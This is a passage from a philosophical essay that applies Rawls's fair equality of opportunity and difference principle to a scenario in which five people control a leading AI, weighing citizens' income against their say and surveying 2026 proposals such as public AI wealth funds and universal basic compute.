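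*Race, Labor, and the Fair Equality of Opportunity Principle* (Shiffrin 2004) relies less on the idea that work is fulfilling. Shiffrin gives three reasons for not treating opportunity like income. First, people's work is often more closely tied to their view of a good life than money is. Second, a job takes up much of a person's time and serves ends they may admire or detest, so having other jobs open to them makes their choice more meaningful even if they never apply for those jobs. Third, work is one of the main ways people contribute to society as equals. Shiffrin adds that positions of power let people influence public affairs.

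She replies to Arneson that his objection would count equally against the basic liberties, since some people care more about money than about free speech. In her view, the parties in the original position want to protect people's ability to reconsider what they value, rather than guess their own tastes. An opportunity can therefore be worth guaranteeing even to someone who does not currently want it.

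Shiffrin's account fits the five posts better than Taylor's, because hereditary control lowers everyone else's standing, including that of people who would never have applied. In one of her examples, which closely resembles the offer in B, racist workers produce more if they may refuse to serve some customers, and the government gives the extra output to the customers they refuse. The victims end up richer, but Shiffrin finds it unthinkable to allow the discrimination for that reason.

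She would go further than Rawls and give fair opportunity the same priority as the basic liberties. Opportunities, like political influence, are competitive, so improving one candidate's chances directly worsens another's.

Arneson and Alexander may well be right that income should sometimes take priority over equal chances, especially when providing them would require enormous spending on education. But this gives little support to a version of B with hereditary posts. Advertising five posts and judging the applicants fairly costs very little, so the five people who hold them would have to explain why the $60,000 depends on keeping others out.

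### Routes into control and evidence of a breach

Rawls compared a fair economy to a series of fair bets. Any result of the bets is fair, provided that people actually make them. A result isn't fair merely because fair betting could have produced it. So the five cannot defend closed access by saying they would have won an open contest.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, formal openness in ordinary jobs requires a firm to advertise the post, accept applications from anyone and choose the best-qualified applicant by criteria relevant to the work. Fair opportunity also requires that social class not affect who becomes qualified. People also reach control of AI in ways other than being hired, and testing each route requires its own evidence.

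| Route | When access is fair | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Founding a company | Equally able and determined people can raise money and buy computing power, whatever their family's wealth | Investors fund founders with similar records at different rates depending on background; existing companies stop suppliers from serving new ones |
| Appointment | The company advertises the post and judges all applicants on merit | Seats go to acquaintances by private invitation; otherwise identical applications get different answers when the school or sex differs |
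| Election | Equally capable candidates can afford to stand and get a hearing | Candidates from poorer families rarely stand or win, despite similar records |
| Inheriting voting shares | Never, if the shares bring control | The will or the trust deed |

Founding a company is the hardest case, because nobody advertises a vacancy and anyone may legally try. Taylor notes that even formal equality of opportunity forbids monopolistic privilege, including barriers to entering an occupation. So even if the five founded their company fairly, they could still breach the principle later, for instance by signing exclusive contracts for all the best chips.

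Inheritance is much easier to judge because, although an heir may be very capable, nobody else could apply. Taylor argues that fair opportunity requires measures such as inheritance taxes and limits on bequests. A country could let the five leave money to their children, after tax, but make the votes lapse, much as the founders' special share at Anthropic lapses once too few founders remain.

Statistics about the five would usually prove little. Suppose a fifth of the people with the necessary talent and willingness come from rich families. A fair process would fill all five posts from rich families only about once in 3,000 times, so that result would be strong evidence of a breach. But it would fill at least three of the five from rich families about 6 per cent of the time, so that result would be suspicious but not proof. Investigators would learn more from the hundreds of researchers and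 managers one level down, and from schools. Shiffrin points out that it is fairly easy to check whether school districts receive equal funding for their pupils.

Comparing only people who are equally willing to seek a position can also miss a breach of fair equality of opportunity. Arneson imagined a society that teaches women not to seek powerful jobs. A man and a woman with equal talent and ambition have equal chances there, but few women develop the ambition. He concluded that Rawls's principle is too weak. *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* replies that Rawls started from the basic structure partly because it shapes people's aims and aspirations, so the principle must cover how ambitions form. On this reading, which seems right, the five could not excuse an all-male shortlist by saying that no women applied, because they would need to know why.

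### An open contest for unlimited power

Now suppose that every twenty years a national contest chooses the five people who get complete control of the AI. Schools are excellent everywhere, anyone may enter, and the examiners do not see names. A million people have the talent and the willingness to compete, 200,000 of them from rich families and 800,000 from other families. Each has a 1 in 200,000 chance of winning, whatever her background.

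This arrangement satisfies fair equality of opportunity. It would still do so if the winners had half as much power, or if they were competing for five jobs as filing clerks. But passing the clerks' jobs from father to son would violate the principle, even though the clerks control nothing. The principle regulates people's chances of reaching a post and does not directly determine how much power the post should carry.

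The contest removes the complaint in section 14, because nobody was shut out by class. The 999,995 losers still live under the decisions of five people, as they would if the five had inherited their posts. This version of B passes this test, but it would fail the earlier test of political liberty if no legislature could overrule the winners.

Rawls was aware of the danger. He wrote that people in a meritocratic society compete for influence and position, and that fair competition gives them only "an equal chance to leave the less fortunate behind". He expected other parts of his theory to prevent this, especially the difference principle and the need to secure the self-respect of the least favoured. That need, he said, limits the forms of hierarchy that justice permits.

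*In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* distinguishes the idea that a post should go to the most suitable candidate from the idea that talented people should get greater rewards for being talented. People often treat both as meritocracy. Winning the contest for a position of control supports only the first idea, so winners cannot justify their power just by saying they earned it. A surgeon who comes top in her exams has a good claim to the hospital job, but her result does not entitle her to operate without consent.

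Fair opportunity limits the winners' power indirectly, because they could use that power to make the next contest unfair. Chambers asks whether egalitarians may relax once young adults have had an equal chance at a first job or a university place. In this example they may not, because by the second contest the five will have spent twenty years controlling an AI that teaches children and assesses applicants. They could have given their own children a far better tutor than anyone else's. A fair second contest therefore requires somebody else to control the teaching, the examinations and the rules of entry. Rawls's demand that institutions prevent "excessive accumulations of property and wealth" serves a similar purpose.

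If the winners held their posts for life, the next contest might come too late for a whole generation. Rawls's wording does not clearly forbid this, because he compares people from different social classes rather than people of different ages. Fixed terms would easily solve this problem, but each group of winners would still have far more authority than anyone else. Whether that inequality is acceptable depends on how much weight the difference principle gives to authority.

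## Weighing authority against income under the difference principle

Suppose arrangement B has passed both earlier tests. The legislature can overrule the five, and everyone with the talent and the will has had a fair chance at their posts. The difference principle now applies, and the $60,000 counts for the first time.

Rawls listed authority separately from income and wealth, but this does not rule out income making up for a lack of authority. In section 11 of *A Theory of Justice*, he accepted "differences in authority" that make everyone better off than equality would. He did so under his looser general conception, but in section 15 he also combined authority and income in one index, weighted by which combination the least advantaged would rationally prefer. A person comparing combinations may well accept less of one good to get more of another.

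Rawls ruled out justifying a difference in authority by citing larger advantages for people in other positions, so the five cannot appeal to their own satisfaction or a rise in average income. They have to show that the least advantaged are better off with $60,000 and little say than with $30,000 and more say.

The comparison below assumes that the index of primary goods includes authority, which the simplest form of the difference principle leaves out. It also assumes that having a say over office-holders counts as having a share of authority.

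### Three ways to combine income and say

Let *y* be the yearly income of the least advantaged in thousands of dollars, and let *a* be their effective say over the leading AI, from 0 if their wishes make no difference to how the system runs to 1 if their wishes count as much as anyone's. Suppose *a* is 0.5 in A, where public institutions represent them imperfectly, and 0.1 in B, where they can only hope that the legislature occasionally overrules the five. These numbers are invented to show how the answer depends on the weight we give to *a*.

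The simplest index is the sum *y* + *wa*, where *w* is the value, in thousands of dollars a year, of going from no say to a full say. A scores 30 + 0.5*w* and B scores 60 + 0.1*w*, so A scores higher if *w* is above 75. That means the 0.4 of a full say that people lose in B would have to be worth more than $30,000 a year to them. On this index, enough extra income can make up for any loss of say. With *w* at 100, for example, B would score higher if it paid more than $70,000 a year.

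Adding authority and income together in a weighted sum assumes that a given amount of authority is always worth the same amount of income. On that assumption, someone with $6,000 a year and someone with $600,000 would accept the same payment for giving up the same amount of authority over AI, although the poorer person presumably needs the money more.

Multiplying the two goods avoids this. The index is then *y*^(1−β)·*a*^β, where *y* is income, *a* is say, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. B doubles income but cuts say to a fifth, so A ranks higher if 5^β is greater than 2^(1−β), that is, if β is above about 0.30. How much income an increase in say is worth now depends on how much of each good people already have. With β at 0.3, an extra hundredth of a full say is worth about $260 a year in A and around ten times that in B, where people have more money and less say.

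If citizens' say in B fell from 0.1 to 0.01, B would need about $160,000 to match A. If it fell to zero, no income would be enough, because the product would be zero. This result adds little to the case against B, because a version of B that gave citizens no say would probably have failed the test of political liberty already. The formula also gives a score of zero to everyone without a say, whether they have $10 a year or $10 million, which cannot be right.

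In a third index, *y*/(*y*+30) + *wa*, the value of income levels off. Income contributes half a point at $30,000 and two thirds of a point at $60,000, and it never reaches one point. A scores higher than B if *w* is above about 0.42. Once *w* reaches 1.25, B cannot match A at any income, because at that weight A scores 1.125 and B can only approach that figure. But a weight of 1.25 makes a full say worth more than the difference between no income and unlimited income. Few people would accept that, whereas 0.42 is at least arguable.

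| Index | A wins when | Income B would need at a higher weight | Could any income be too little? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y* + *wa* | *w* is above 75 | $70,000 if *w* is 100 | No |
| *y*^(1−β)·*a*^β | β is above about 0.30 | $150,000 if β is 0.5 | Only if B leaves people no say at all |
| *y*/(*y*+30) + *wa* | *w* is above about 0.42 | $270,000 if *w* is 1 | Yes, once *w* reaches 1.25 |

The thresholds also depend on the scale we use to measure say. If we halved both scores, to 0.25 and 0.05, the sum's threshold would double to 150 and the product's would stay at 0.30. If we instead added 0.1 to both scores, the sum's threshold would stay at 75 and the product's would rise to about 0.39. A weight therefore means little unless its author explains the scale for say.

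### Which assumptions Rawls supports

Rawls needed the index only to rank arrangements. Once we know who the least advantaged are, he wrote, "only ordinal judgments" are necessary, so we don't have to measure how much better one arrangement is than another. The important difference between the three formulas is the rate at which each allows authority over AI to be exchanged for income.

Rawls never suggested that the rate of exchange between authority and income is constant. He did call income an all-purpose means with an exchange value, but that concerns what money can buy, and citizens normally cannot buy authority. He also did not treat authority as a good whose absence no amount of other goods could make up for. He reserved that kind of protection for the basic liberties and, less confidently, for fair opportunity.

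The third formula, in which extra income matters less and less, has somewhat better support. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, quotes a passage from the first edition in which Rawls argued that further economic and social advantages matter less, relative to liberty, as civilisation advances. But authority is itself a social advantage, so by this argument its value would fall along with that of money. Rawls later rewrote the opening of the section containing this passage to correct what he called a serious mistake.

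A better reason to think the value of income levels off comes from Rawls's 1990 preface, where he says the index reflects people's needs as citizens rather than their preferences. People can have enough of what they need, even if they would always like more. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls also denied that the difference principle requires endless growth in the incomes of the poorest. That passage is only suggestive, because he was discussing growth over generations rather than a choice between two arrangements. Even if the value of income does level off, nothing he wrote determines how large *w* should be.

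The comparison also depends on its starting point. In *A Theory of Justice*, people start with similar rights and duties as well as equal incomes. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, points out that Rawls's later defense of the difference principle as a form of reciprocity starts from an equal division of income and wealth. Suppose that under full equality everyone would have $20,000 and an equal say over AI. If we look only at income, B triples what the poorest have. But they also no longer have an equal say, and we cannot tell whether B is an improvement until somebody decides how to weigh that loss against the gain in income.

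### The indexing problem

In *The Indexing Problem*, the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2022) poses almost exactly this choice, asking how a rational person behind the veil of ignorance should respond to an offer of "greater income but less power". The choice is easy if one option gives at least as much of every good. Otherwise the parties need an index that combines the goods into one measure. In an earlier post, *The Indexing Problem Part One*, Wolff (2013) called Rawls's discussion of this index "arbitrary in the extreme". The economist Kenneth Arrow had made a similar complaint forty years before that post. Rawls introduced primary goods partly to avoid comparing people's satisfactions, but Arrow thought that combining several goods into one index was just as difficult in principle.

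One way to study the problem is to treat each good as a voter. Positions in society rank in one order by income and in another by authority, and the index has to combine the two rankings as an election would. Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any voting rule that meets a few modest conditions must let one voter decide every time. Charles Plott published an impossibility result about Rawls's theory in this tradition in 1978. Economists who continued this work found that only very crude methods fit Rawls's argument, in which some goods count for vastly more than others. The three formulas above avoid the difficulty because they use amounts of income and authority instead of rankings, but nobody has the scale they need to measure amounts of authority.

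The economist Marc Fleurbaey found a problem that remains even with a perfect scale. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, considers an index that ranks people's situations completely and consistently, taking into account both what they have and what they prefer. He assumes that preferences are continuous and that everyone prefers more of each good to less. He then proposes two conditions:

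- **Dominance:** a person who has more of every good than another person is better off, whatever the two of them prefer.
- **Respect for preferences:** a person is better off with one bundle of goods than with another if she prefers it.

Fleurbaey proved that no index can meet both conditions for all bundles unless everyone ranks the bundles in the same order.

The proof is short, and A and B can illustrate it. Imagine a cook who cares mostly about income and a porter who cares mostly about having a say. The cook would rather have $60,000 and a say of 0.10 than $32,000 and a say of 0.52. The porter would rather have $30,000 and a say of 0.50 than $62,000 and a say of 0.12. Now compare them in four steps:

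1. The cook with $32,000 and 0.52 is better off than the porter with $30,000 and 0.50, because she has more of both goods.
2. The porter with $30,000 and 0.50 is better off than he would be with $62,000 and 0.12, because he prefers it.
3. The porter with $62,000 and 0.12 is better off than the cook with $60,000 and 0.10, because he has more of both.
4. The cook with $60,000 and 0.10 is better off than she would be with $32,000 and 0.52, because she prefers it.

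The chain ends where it started, so the cook with $32,000 would have to be better off than herself. Neither person has unusual tastes. The contradiction requires only two people who disagree about how much income a given say over AI is worth, and any real society has many such people.

Some philosophers have tried to do without a complete index. Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, argues that Rawls gave no adequate directions for building one, and replaces it with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities. A partial ordering ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. This avoids unjustified rankings, but if A and B are unranked, neither side can use the principle against the other.

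Comparing arrangements only on the goods we have figures for is also risky. Suppose four arrangements have the following scores for income and authority, in that order: (3, 1), (2, unknown), (1, 3) and (unknown, 2). Each beats the next on the only good we can compare, and the last beats the first, so none is best. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, proves that such cycles can arise even if the rule requires an improvement in every respect except the one we cannot compare.

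### Does only the least advantaged group's index matter?

Rawls thought the problem was smaller than it looked, because the difference principle needs an index only for the least advantaged. We don't need to score the better-off precisely if we are sure they are better off, and often they have more of every good. This is enough to identify the worst-off people in B.

Rawls's only suggestion for comparing the group's positions in A and B, however, was to use the preferences of a representative member. Fleurbaey finds this vague and thinks it seems to involve some kind of averaging. If the cook and the porter both belong to the group, no single person can represent both.

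In a passage of *Social Unity and Primary Goods* that Fleurbaey quotes, Rawls gave the more radical answer that constructing the index is "a moral and practical problem", not the measurement of a psychological attribute. He therefore does not have to respect each person's preferences in the way that leads to the contradiction. He can say that the cook and the porter need the same things as citizens, and give both the same weights even if each complains about the result.

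The philosopher Richard Arneson argued in 1990 that these weights would impose one view of the good life on people who do not share it. He thought that if Rawls instead let the weights follow each person's preferences, the theory would become one about satisfaction. Rawls later conceded that the index problem would be insoluble unless citizens' plans of life required roughly the same primary goods. That condition is plausible for income but less so for a say over AI, in which many people have no interest. Still, even if the cook never wants to vote on an AI's instructions, she may need some protection against instructions written without regard for people like her. Her need is a reason to give a say over AI some weight, but it is not enough to determine how much.

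Fleurbaey suggests a way out of Arneson's dilemma. We choose a reference bundle, such as $40,000 and a say of 0.4. Each person's score is the multiple of that bundle that she would consider exactly as good as what she has. This method respects preferences without measuring satisfaction, but it gives up dominance for most bundles.

The result then depends on which bundle we use as the reference. If we use A's bundle, everyone scores 1 in A and the porter scores less than 1 in B, so A has the higher minimum score. If we use B's bundle, everyone scores 1 in B and the cook scores less than 1 in A, so B has the higher minimum. Fleurbaey mentions an equal share of all resources as a possible standard, which would suit Rawls's starting point. If the reference were $20,000 and a full say, the people who care most about having a say would generally have the lowest scores in both arrangements. Since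 they prefer A, A would have the higher minimum.

Looking only at the bottom group also leaves out everyone in the middle. A surgeon and an electrician lose as much say in B as a cleaner does, but their losses cannot change the result if B is even slightly better for the cleaner. Arrow objected that the difference principle lets the smallest benefit to the worst-off outweigh any loss to people above them, as long as those people do not end up below the worst-off. Rawls replied that in practice everyone's prospects tend to rise and fall together. Arrow answered that if they did, the principle would recommend the same policies as maximising total satisfaction. In B, people's prospects do not move together, since the poorest gain income while nearly everybody loses authority.

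### Spreading power in advance

O'Neill thinks the difference principle, properly understood, already counts against arrangements like B. In his third argument for economic democracy, he points out that the principle covers the powers of office and the social bases of self-respect as well as income, so a society cannot satisfy it by letting steep hierarchies form and then sending money to those at the bottom. He adds that such payments tend to lower the recipients' status and self-respect. If so, part of the extra $30,000 in B only makes up for damage the payment itself does.

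He borrows an example from Samuel Freeman, a leading interpreter of Rawls. A society votes to reorganise its economy to give workers more control over their working conditions and over production. Its least advantaged members then have more authority and firmer grounds for self-respect than they would in a capitalist welfare state.

Rawls drew a similar contrast in the 1990 preface. A welfare state redistributes income at the end of each period to people who have fallen behind. In a property-owning democracy, laws on inheritance and education spread capital and skills widely from the beginning, so that a small part of society cannot control the economy and, indirectly, politics. Rawls wrote that the difference principle has its full force in a property-owning democracy or a liberal socialist system, rather than in a welfare state.

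Applied to AI, this would mean giving citizens a share in control before the system starts operating, instead of a share of the revenue afterwards. If the government gave every citizen non-voting shares, like those some of Anthropic's investors hold, it would spread wealth in advance but leave all the authority with the five.

O'Neill also appeals to Rawls's "strains of commitment", the difficulty people have keeping to principles that ask too much of them. Rawls feared that a society which guaranteed only a decent minimum would leave its worst-off members "withdrawn and cynical", even if they were not very poor. O'Neill thinks a difference principle limited to income would have the same result. The five can reply that Rawls was criticising a rule that lets the rich gain at the expense of the poor, whereas in B the poor have the highest income on offer. This is a fair reply about income,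 but the people in B may feel left out because they have no part in the decisions, and more money would not change that.

O'Neill argues convincingly that authority belongs in the index and that a cheque does not raise *a*, but less convincingly that payments cannot satisfy the principle. He accepts that legislators will have to judge complex trade-offs between income and status, self-respect and economic power. If they may trade these goods at all, then some amount of money may compensate for some loss of power. To rule out B, O'Neill would have to show that *w* is above 75, or defend an index in which no amount of money can compensate for a large enough loss of say, and he does neither.

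### Safety under expert or unified control

So far the least advantaged have gained only money under B, but the five could also offer them safety. Competition gives AI developers a reason to hurry, as Anthropic's short delay in 2026 illustrated, but a single controller could wait a year. Experts may also notice dangers that a citizens' panel would miss, and five people can reach a decision faster than several public institutions.

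Rawls gives this defence some support. In section 16 of *A Theory of Justice*, he treats public order, health and safety as common interests. Because these concern everyone, we may rank institutions by how efficiently they serve them, without asking who gains most. The five could argue that keeping AI safe is also a common interest. This would justify them in taking the measures that safety requires, but it would not obviously justify their control over everything else the AI does.

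The defence can make a large difference to the numbers. Suppose that a disaster would leave the least advantaged with nothing, and that its yearly probability is 1 per cent in A and 0.2 per cent in B. Over forty years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 33 per cent in A and 8 per cent in B. If we multiply each arrangement's score on the simple sum by its chance of surviving that long, A wins only if *w* is above about 146, nearly double the original threshold. If B is the more dangerous arrangement and the two probabilities change places, the threshold falls to about 32. (This calculation needs more than Rawls's ordinal judgments, because it multiplies scores by probabilities.)

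Nobody has measured these probabilities, and there are reasons to expect either result. The five can avoid a race, but if they make a serious mistake, no rival laboratory is close enough to the frontier to notice it, and citizens have few ways to replace them quickly. They might also be too relaxed about dangers that mostly threaten other people. The offer of safety is therefore only as credible as the evidence for it, and outsiders would need access to the system to check it.

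The arguments from expertise and from unity also don't show that B is needed, because a country can put one expert agency in charge of frontier AI and still let the legislature dismiss its directors. Suppose this arrangement, C, gives the least advantaged $55,000 and a say of 0.4. C beats B on the simple sum if *w* is above about 17, and on the product if β is above about 0.06, so even someone who thinks that say is worth very little would choose C. Since the difference principle compares all feasible schemes, the five have to show that C is impossible, or that it would be much poorer or more dangerous than B.

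They could say that the $60,000 depends on their being free to act as they choose. Rawls accepted incentives, but in *Justice as Fairness* he also discussed cases in which the better-off gain enormously while the poorest gain very little. He expected fair opportunity and open competition to make such cases rare, because they would prevent well-trained people from uniting to raise their own incomes. He contrasted doctors, who might restrict entry to their profession, with opera singers, who earn a lot because few people can do what they do. If competition failed among doctors, he would try to restore it, and he admitted that he might even have to reconsider the difference principle.

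The five resemble the doctors more than the singers. They have no competitors, so they could keep most of what the AI produces and give the poorest just enough to make them better off than under A. The $60,000 would then be what the five are willing to hand over, and a scheme with less concentrated control might pay the poorest more.

### When unequal authority gives everyone more say

Unequal authority could also raise *a* itself. Such an inequality would be much easier to justify, because the least advantaged would have more authority than under equality and nobody would need to weigh authority against income.

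Trade unions are an example. Ten thousand workers who each negotiate alone with a large employer have equal authority and hardly any influence. If they elect a small committee to bargain for them and agree to follow its decisions, the committee has far more authority than an ordinary member, but each member now has some effect on wages and hours. The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose that voters want slower development, and that twenty separate public bodies each control one developer. No body can slow its developer without letting it fall behind the others, so the voters have little influence. A single body with authority over all twenty developers could slow them together, as the voters want.

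Concentrating authority can increase the authority of those with the least only if we measure it by people's effect on what happens. If we measured it by their share of the total, one person's gain would always be another's loss. Political influence may work that way, given Rawls's point about the limited space of the political process. Control over AI is partly different, because badly organised institutions can leave everyone with less of it. For example, an equal share in deciding whether to stop a dangerous system has no effect if nobody can stop it.

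The union's members have more say only because they can replace the committee and because the committee needs their support in a strike. If the committee could run the factory without them, they would have given up their authority and got nothing in return. The five in B are closer to that hypothetical committee. They may have the power to slow AI development, but the least advantaged cannot make them use it, which is why *a* is only 0.1.

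The five could raise *a* by giving voters a way to remove them, publishing their reasons and letting an independent body test the system. If *a* rose to 0.4 while income stayed at $60,000, A would win on the simple sum only with a weight above 300. If *a* rose above 0.5, the least advantaged would have more income and more say under B, so A could not win at any weight.

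## Judging offers of money or access in place of control

The five could also leave citizens with as little say as they have now and compensate them in some other way. Most real offers to people who will not control AI are of this kind, such as cash, shares in AI companies' profits and free use of AI systems. To judge such an offer, we need to know whether it provides income, access or authority, who could reduce or stop it, and whether the recipients could enforce it in court.

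### Cash and public funds

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), one of the first detailed proposals, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits before anyone knows which companies will succeed. In their example, a company would owe 1 per cent of its profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profits would owe $209 billion, or about $26 for each person alive.

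O'Keefe and colleagues wanted this promise to be legally binding. But normally only the parties to a contract can sue to enforce it, so the companies would also have to give that right to the recipients or somebody acting for them.

More recent proposals mostly rely on governments to pay. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elon Musk's call for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best response to unemployment caused by AI. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in an essay that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support, perhaps funded by taxes on the relevant companies. In Britain, the minister Jason Stockwood called for a universal basic income to cushion job losses, according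 to Rogelberg's *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (2026). All three proposals offer income, and a legislature that granted the payments could later cut them.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to invest in AI companies and firms that adopt their products. The returns could go directly to citizens. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the company did not specify who would provide the initial money. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so nobody could hold the company to them.

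By July OpenAI was discussing giving the American government 5 per cent of its shares, although Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other developers to give a similar stake, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. The government would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI could change its mind at any time before the transfer, and afterwards citizens would depend on whatever rules Congress wrote for the fund.

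Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a compulsory version in June 2026, a bill that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand half their stock to a public fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 per cent a year would initially give every American slightly more than $1,000. This is the only one of these proposals that would clearly transfer authority, because a public commission would vote the fund's shares.

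The money in Sanders's plan is less secure than the votes. Congress would have to appropriate it every year. The fund could not sell its stock, so the payments would have to come from company dividends. Roll Call reports that Sanders admitted many AI firms make no profit.

Sanders told NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "was not enthusiastic" about the plan when they met. This is Sanders's account of a private meeting, but it fits what Altman has proposed in public. Hertz, of University College London's Policy Lab, observes that Altman would have governments distribute the returns from AI while the chips, models and platforms stay in a few hands. She also asks who would pay people in countries that have no leading AI company, since most of these plans cover the citizens of one country. She suggests an international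 fund, financed by a small levy on the largest AI and cloud companies.

### Offers of access

In May 2024 Altman wondered on a podcast whether "universal basic compute" might work better than a basic income. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he imagined everybody getting "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. TechSpot reports that he gave no further detail.

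The missing detail matters because it determines whether people would control the AI they use. If they could run any model they liked on their slice of compute, they would control that model much as someone with her own copy of the weights does. If they only got time on GPT-7, as Altman's wording suggests, OpenAI would still write its standing instructions and decide when to replace it. The right to resell would also turn the slice into income for anyone who needed cash more than compute, and the five could buy up the slices.

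Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has suggested "universal basic provision", in which people receive intelligence itself. Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman says we won't need "hard dollars"* quotes him comparing cheap, abundant AI to having "a team of support around you". He concedes that people would still need some cash for physical goods. Such support would be valuable, but somebody else would choose the AI, set its rules and be able to withdraw it.

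OpenAI's April paper contains the best argument for access as a route to authority. In a passage that Gardels quotes, the company says that control will end up concentrated unless people everywhere can use AI to gain "real influence" over their jobs, the economy and politics. Access could well give people that influence. Tenants who use a chatbot to prepare a legal case gain influence over their landlord, but not over the company that runs the chatbot. The paper also says that taking part in the AI economy should not depend on access to the most powerful models, which the five could accept in full while keeping their best system to themselves.

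According to The Decoder, the paper compares access to AI with literacy and electricity. Nobody can take away a person's ability to read, and in many countries the law restricts when a power company may cut off electricity and lets customers complain to a regulator. AI users have few such protections. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many paying subscribers complained, and OpenAI restored the model for them within days, although they had no right to it.

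Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits of frontier models and created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. OpenAI may have done so because it wanted the federal government to set the rules. Even so, people offered access should ask for a law or contract that guarantees it.

| Offer | What people would get | Who could reduce or stop it | What recipients could enforce |
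|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020) | Income | The company, until it signs | The contract, if it gives them that right |
| Federal cheques (Musk, 2026) | Income | Congress and the president | The amount in the current law |
| Donated shares (OpenAI, 2026) | Income | The company before the gift, Congress afterwards | Nothing until Congress writes the rules |
| Compulsory shares (Sanders, 2026) | Income, and votes that a commission casts | Congress, and company boards by paying no dividend | A payment that Congress has already approved |
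| Universal basic compute (Altman, 2024) | Access that they can sell | The developer | Nothing in the proposal so far |
| Universal basic provision (Suleyman, 2025) | Access | The developer | Nothing in the proposal so far |

### Payments that somebody can stop

Suppose the five pay the extra $30,000 out of their own profits and keep the right to stop. A cleaner in B now has a mortgage she can afford only on $60,000. Her representative proposes a law to change the AI's standing instructions, and the five say the payments may end if it passes. She might well ask her representative to drop the bill. The five could get the same result without saying anything, because everyone knows they can stop paying.

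The payment was supposed to make up for her lack of control over the five, but it has given them more control over her. A larger payment would give them even more. The payment is now half of her $60,000 income. If the five increased it enough to raise her income to $150,000, it would be four fifths of her income, and she would have far more to lose by opposing them.

Most of the 2026 proposals avoid this problem by making the government the payer. This is an improvement, because people then depend on officials they can vote out. But they may still lose the money for reasons unrelated to their needs. Ephram Nestor paid into American Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension under a 1954 law. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension by five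 votes to four and held that workers have no accrued property right in their benefits.

A government that pays its citizens out of AI profits may also become less willing to restrict AI. Prospect argues that hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would give the American government a strong reason to want the companies to succeed, and that Altman may regard 5 per cent as cheap insurance against regulation. Axios makes a similar point about decisions to limit a model's release. Prospect also cites Norway, which still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic, but this evidence is suggestive at best because Norway might do so without its oil fund.

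Semafor quotes President Trump explaining the appeal of public stakes to reporters: if Americans benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better". A payment may therefore weaken both the government's willingness to overrule the five and the public's desire for it to do so.

### Securing the money in advance

The defender of B can reply that careful drafting would answer all this. The five could put enough money into an independent fund before they take control, and the constitution could give every citizen a right to the income and let her sue for it. The five would then have no payment to withhold. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *A Republican Right to Basic Income?* (2007) that a secure income protects people from domination, because someone who can afford to leave a bad employer does not have to please him. A cleaner with a guaranteed $60,000 could campaign against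 the five without worrying about how to pay her mortgage.

This reply removes much of the dependence, provided the guarantee covers the payment as well as the fund. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-financed fund for decades, and *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites it as a precedent. The state's constitution protects the fund's principal but does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, which cut each resident's payment to $1,022. The state supreme court upheld the veto a year later.

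A government would find it much harder, politically and legally, to take savings outright from accounts in people's own names than to reduce next year's dividend. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels recommend giving people assets from the start instead of transferring income to them afterwards. They point to Australia's compulsory retirement savings, which have grown to nearly $4.2 trillion since 1992, and to the new Trump Accounts, which start American children off with $1,000. A government can still tax such savings or change the age at which people may withdraw them.

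To prefund the extra $30,000, a fund that pays out 5 per cent a year would need $600,000 for each person. Norway's fund, one of the largest in the world, holds more than $390,000 per citizen according to Prospect, which would yield about $19,500 at the same rate. Sanders's fund would hold roughly $20,000 for each American. The five might reduce the bill by paying only the least advantaged, but they would still need an enormous sum before their AI had earned most of its profits. Hertz instead expects the owners to secure their wealth first and then have little reason to give it up.

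The payments also depend on what the fund invests in. If it held only the five's own shares, they could shrink the payments by cutting dividends. A fund that spread its money widely, as OpenAI's proposal allows, would be safer, although in B most other companies rely on the same AI. The guarantee also sets the number of dollars but not what they will buy. If the five's system runs the shops, clinics and landlords' offices, they could raise what they charge for it and recover part of the $60,000 through higher prices. A legislature that could overrule them on prices and service would solve this, and any version of B that has passed the test of political liberty has one.

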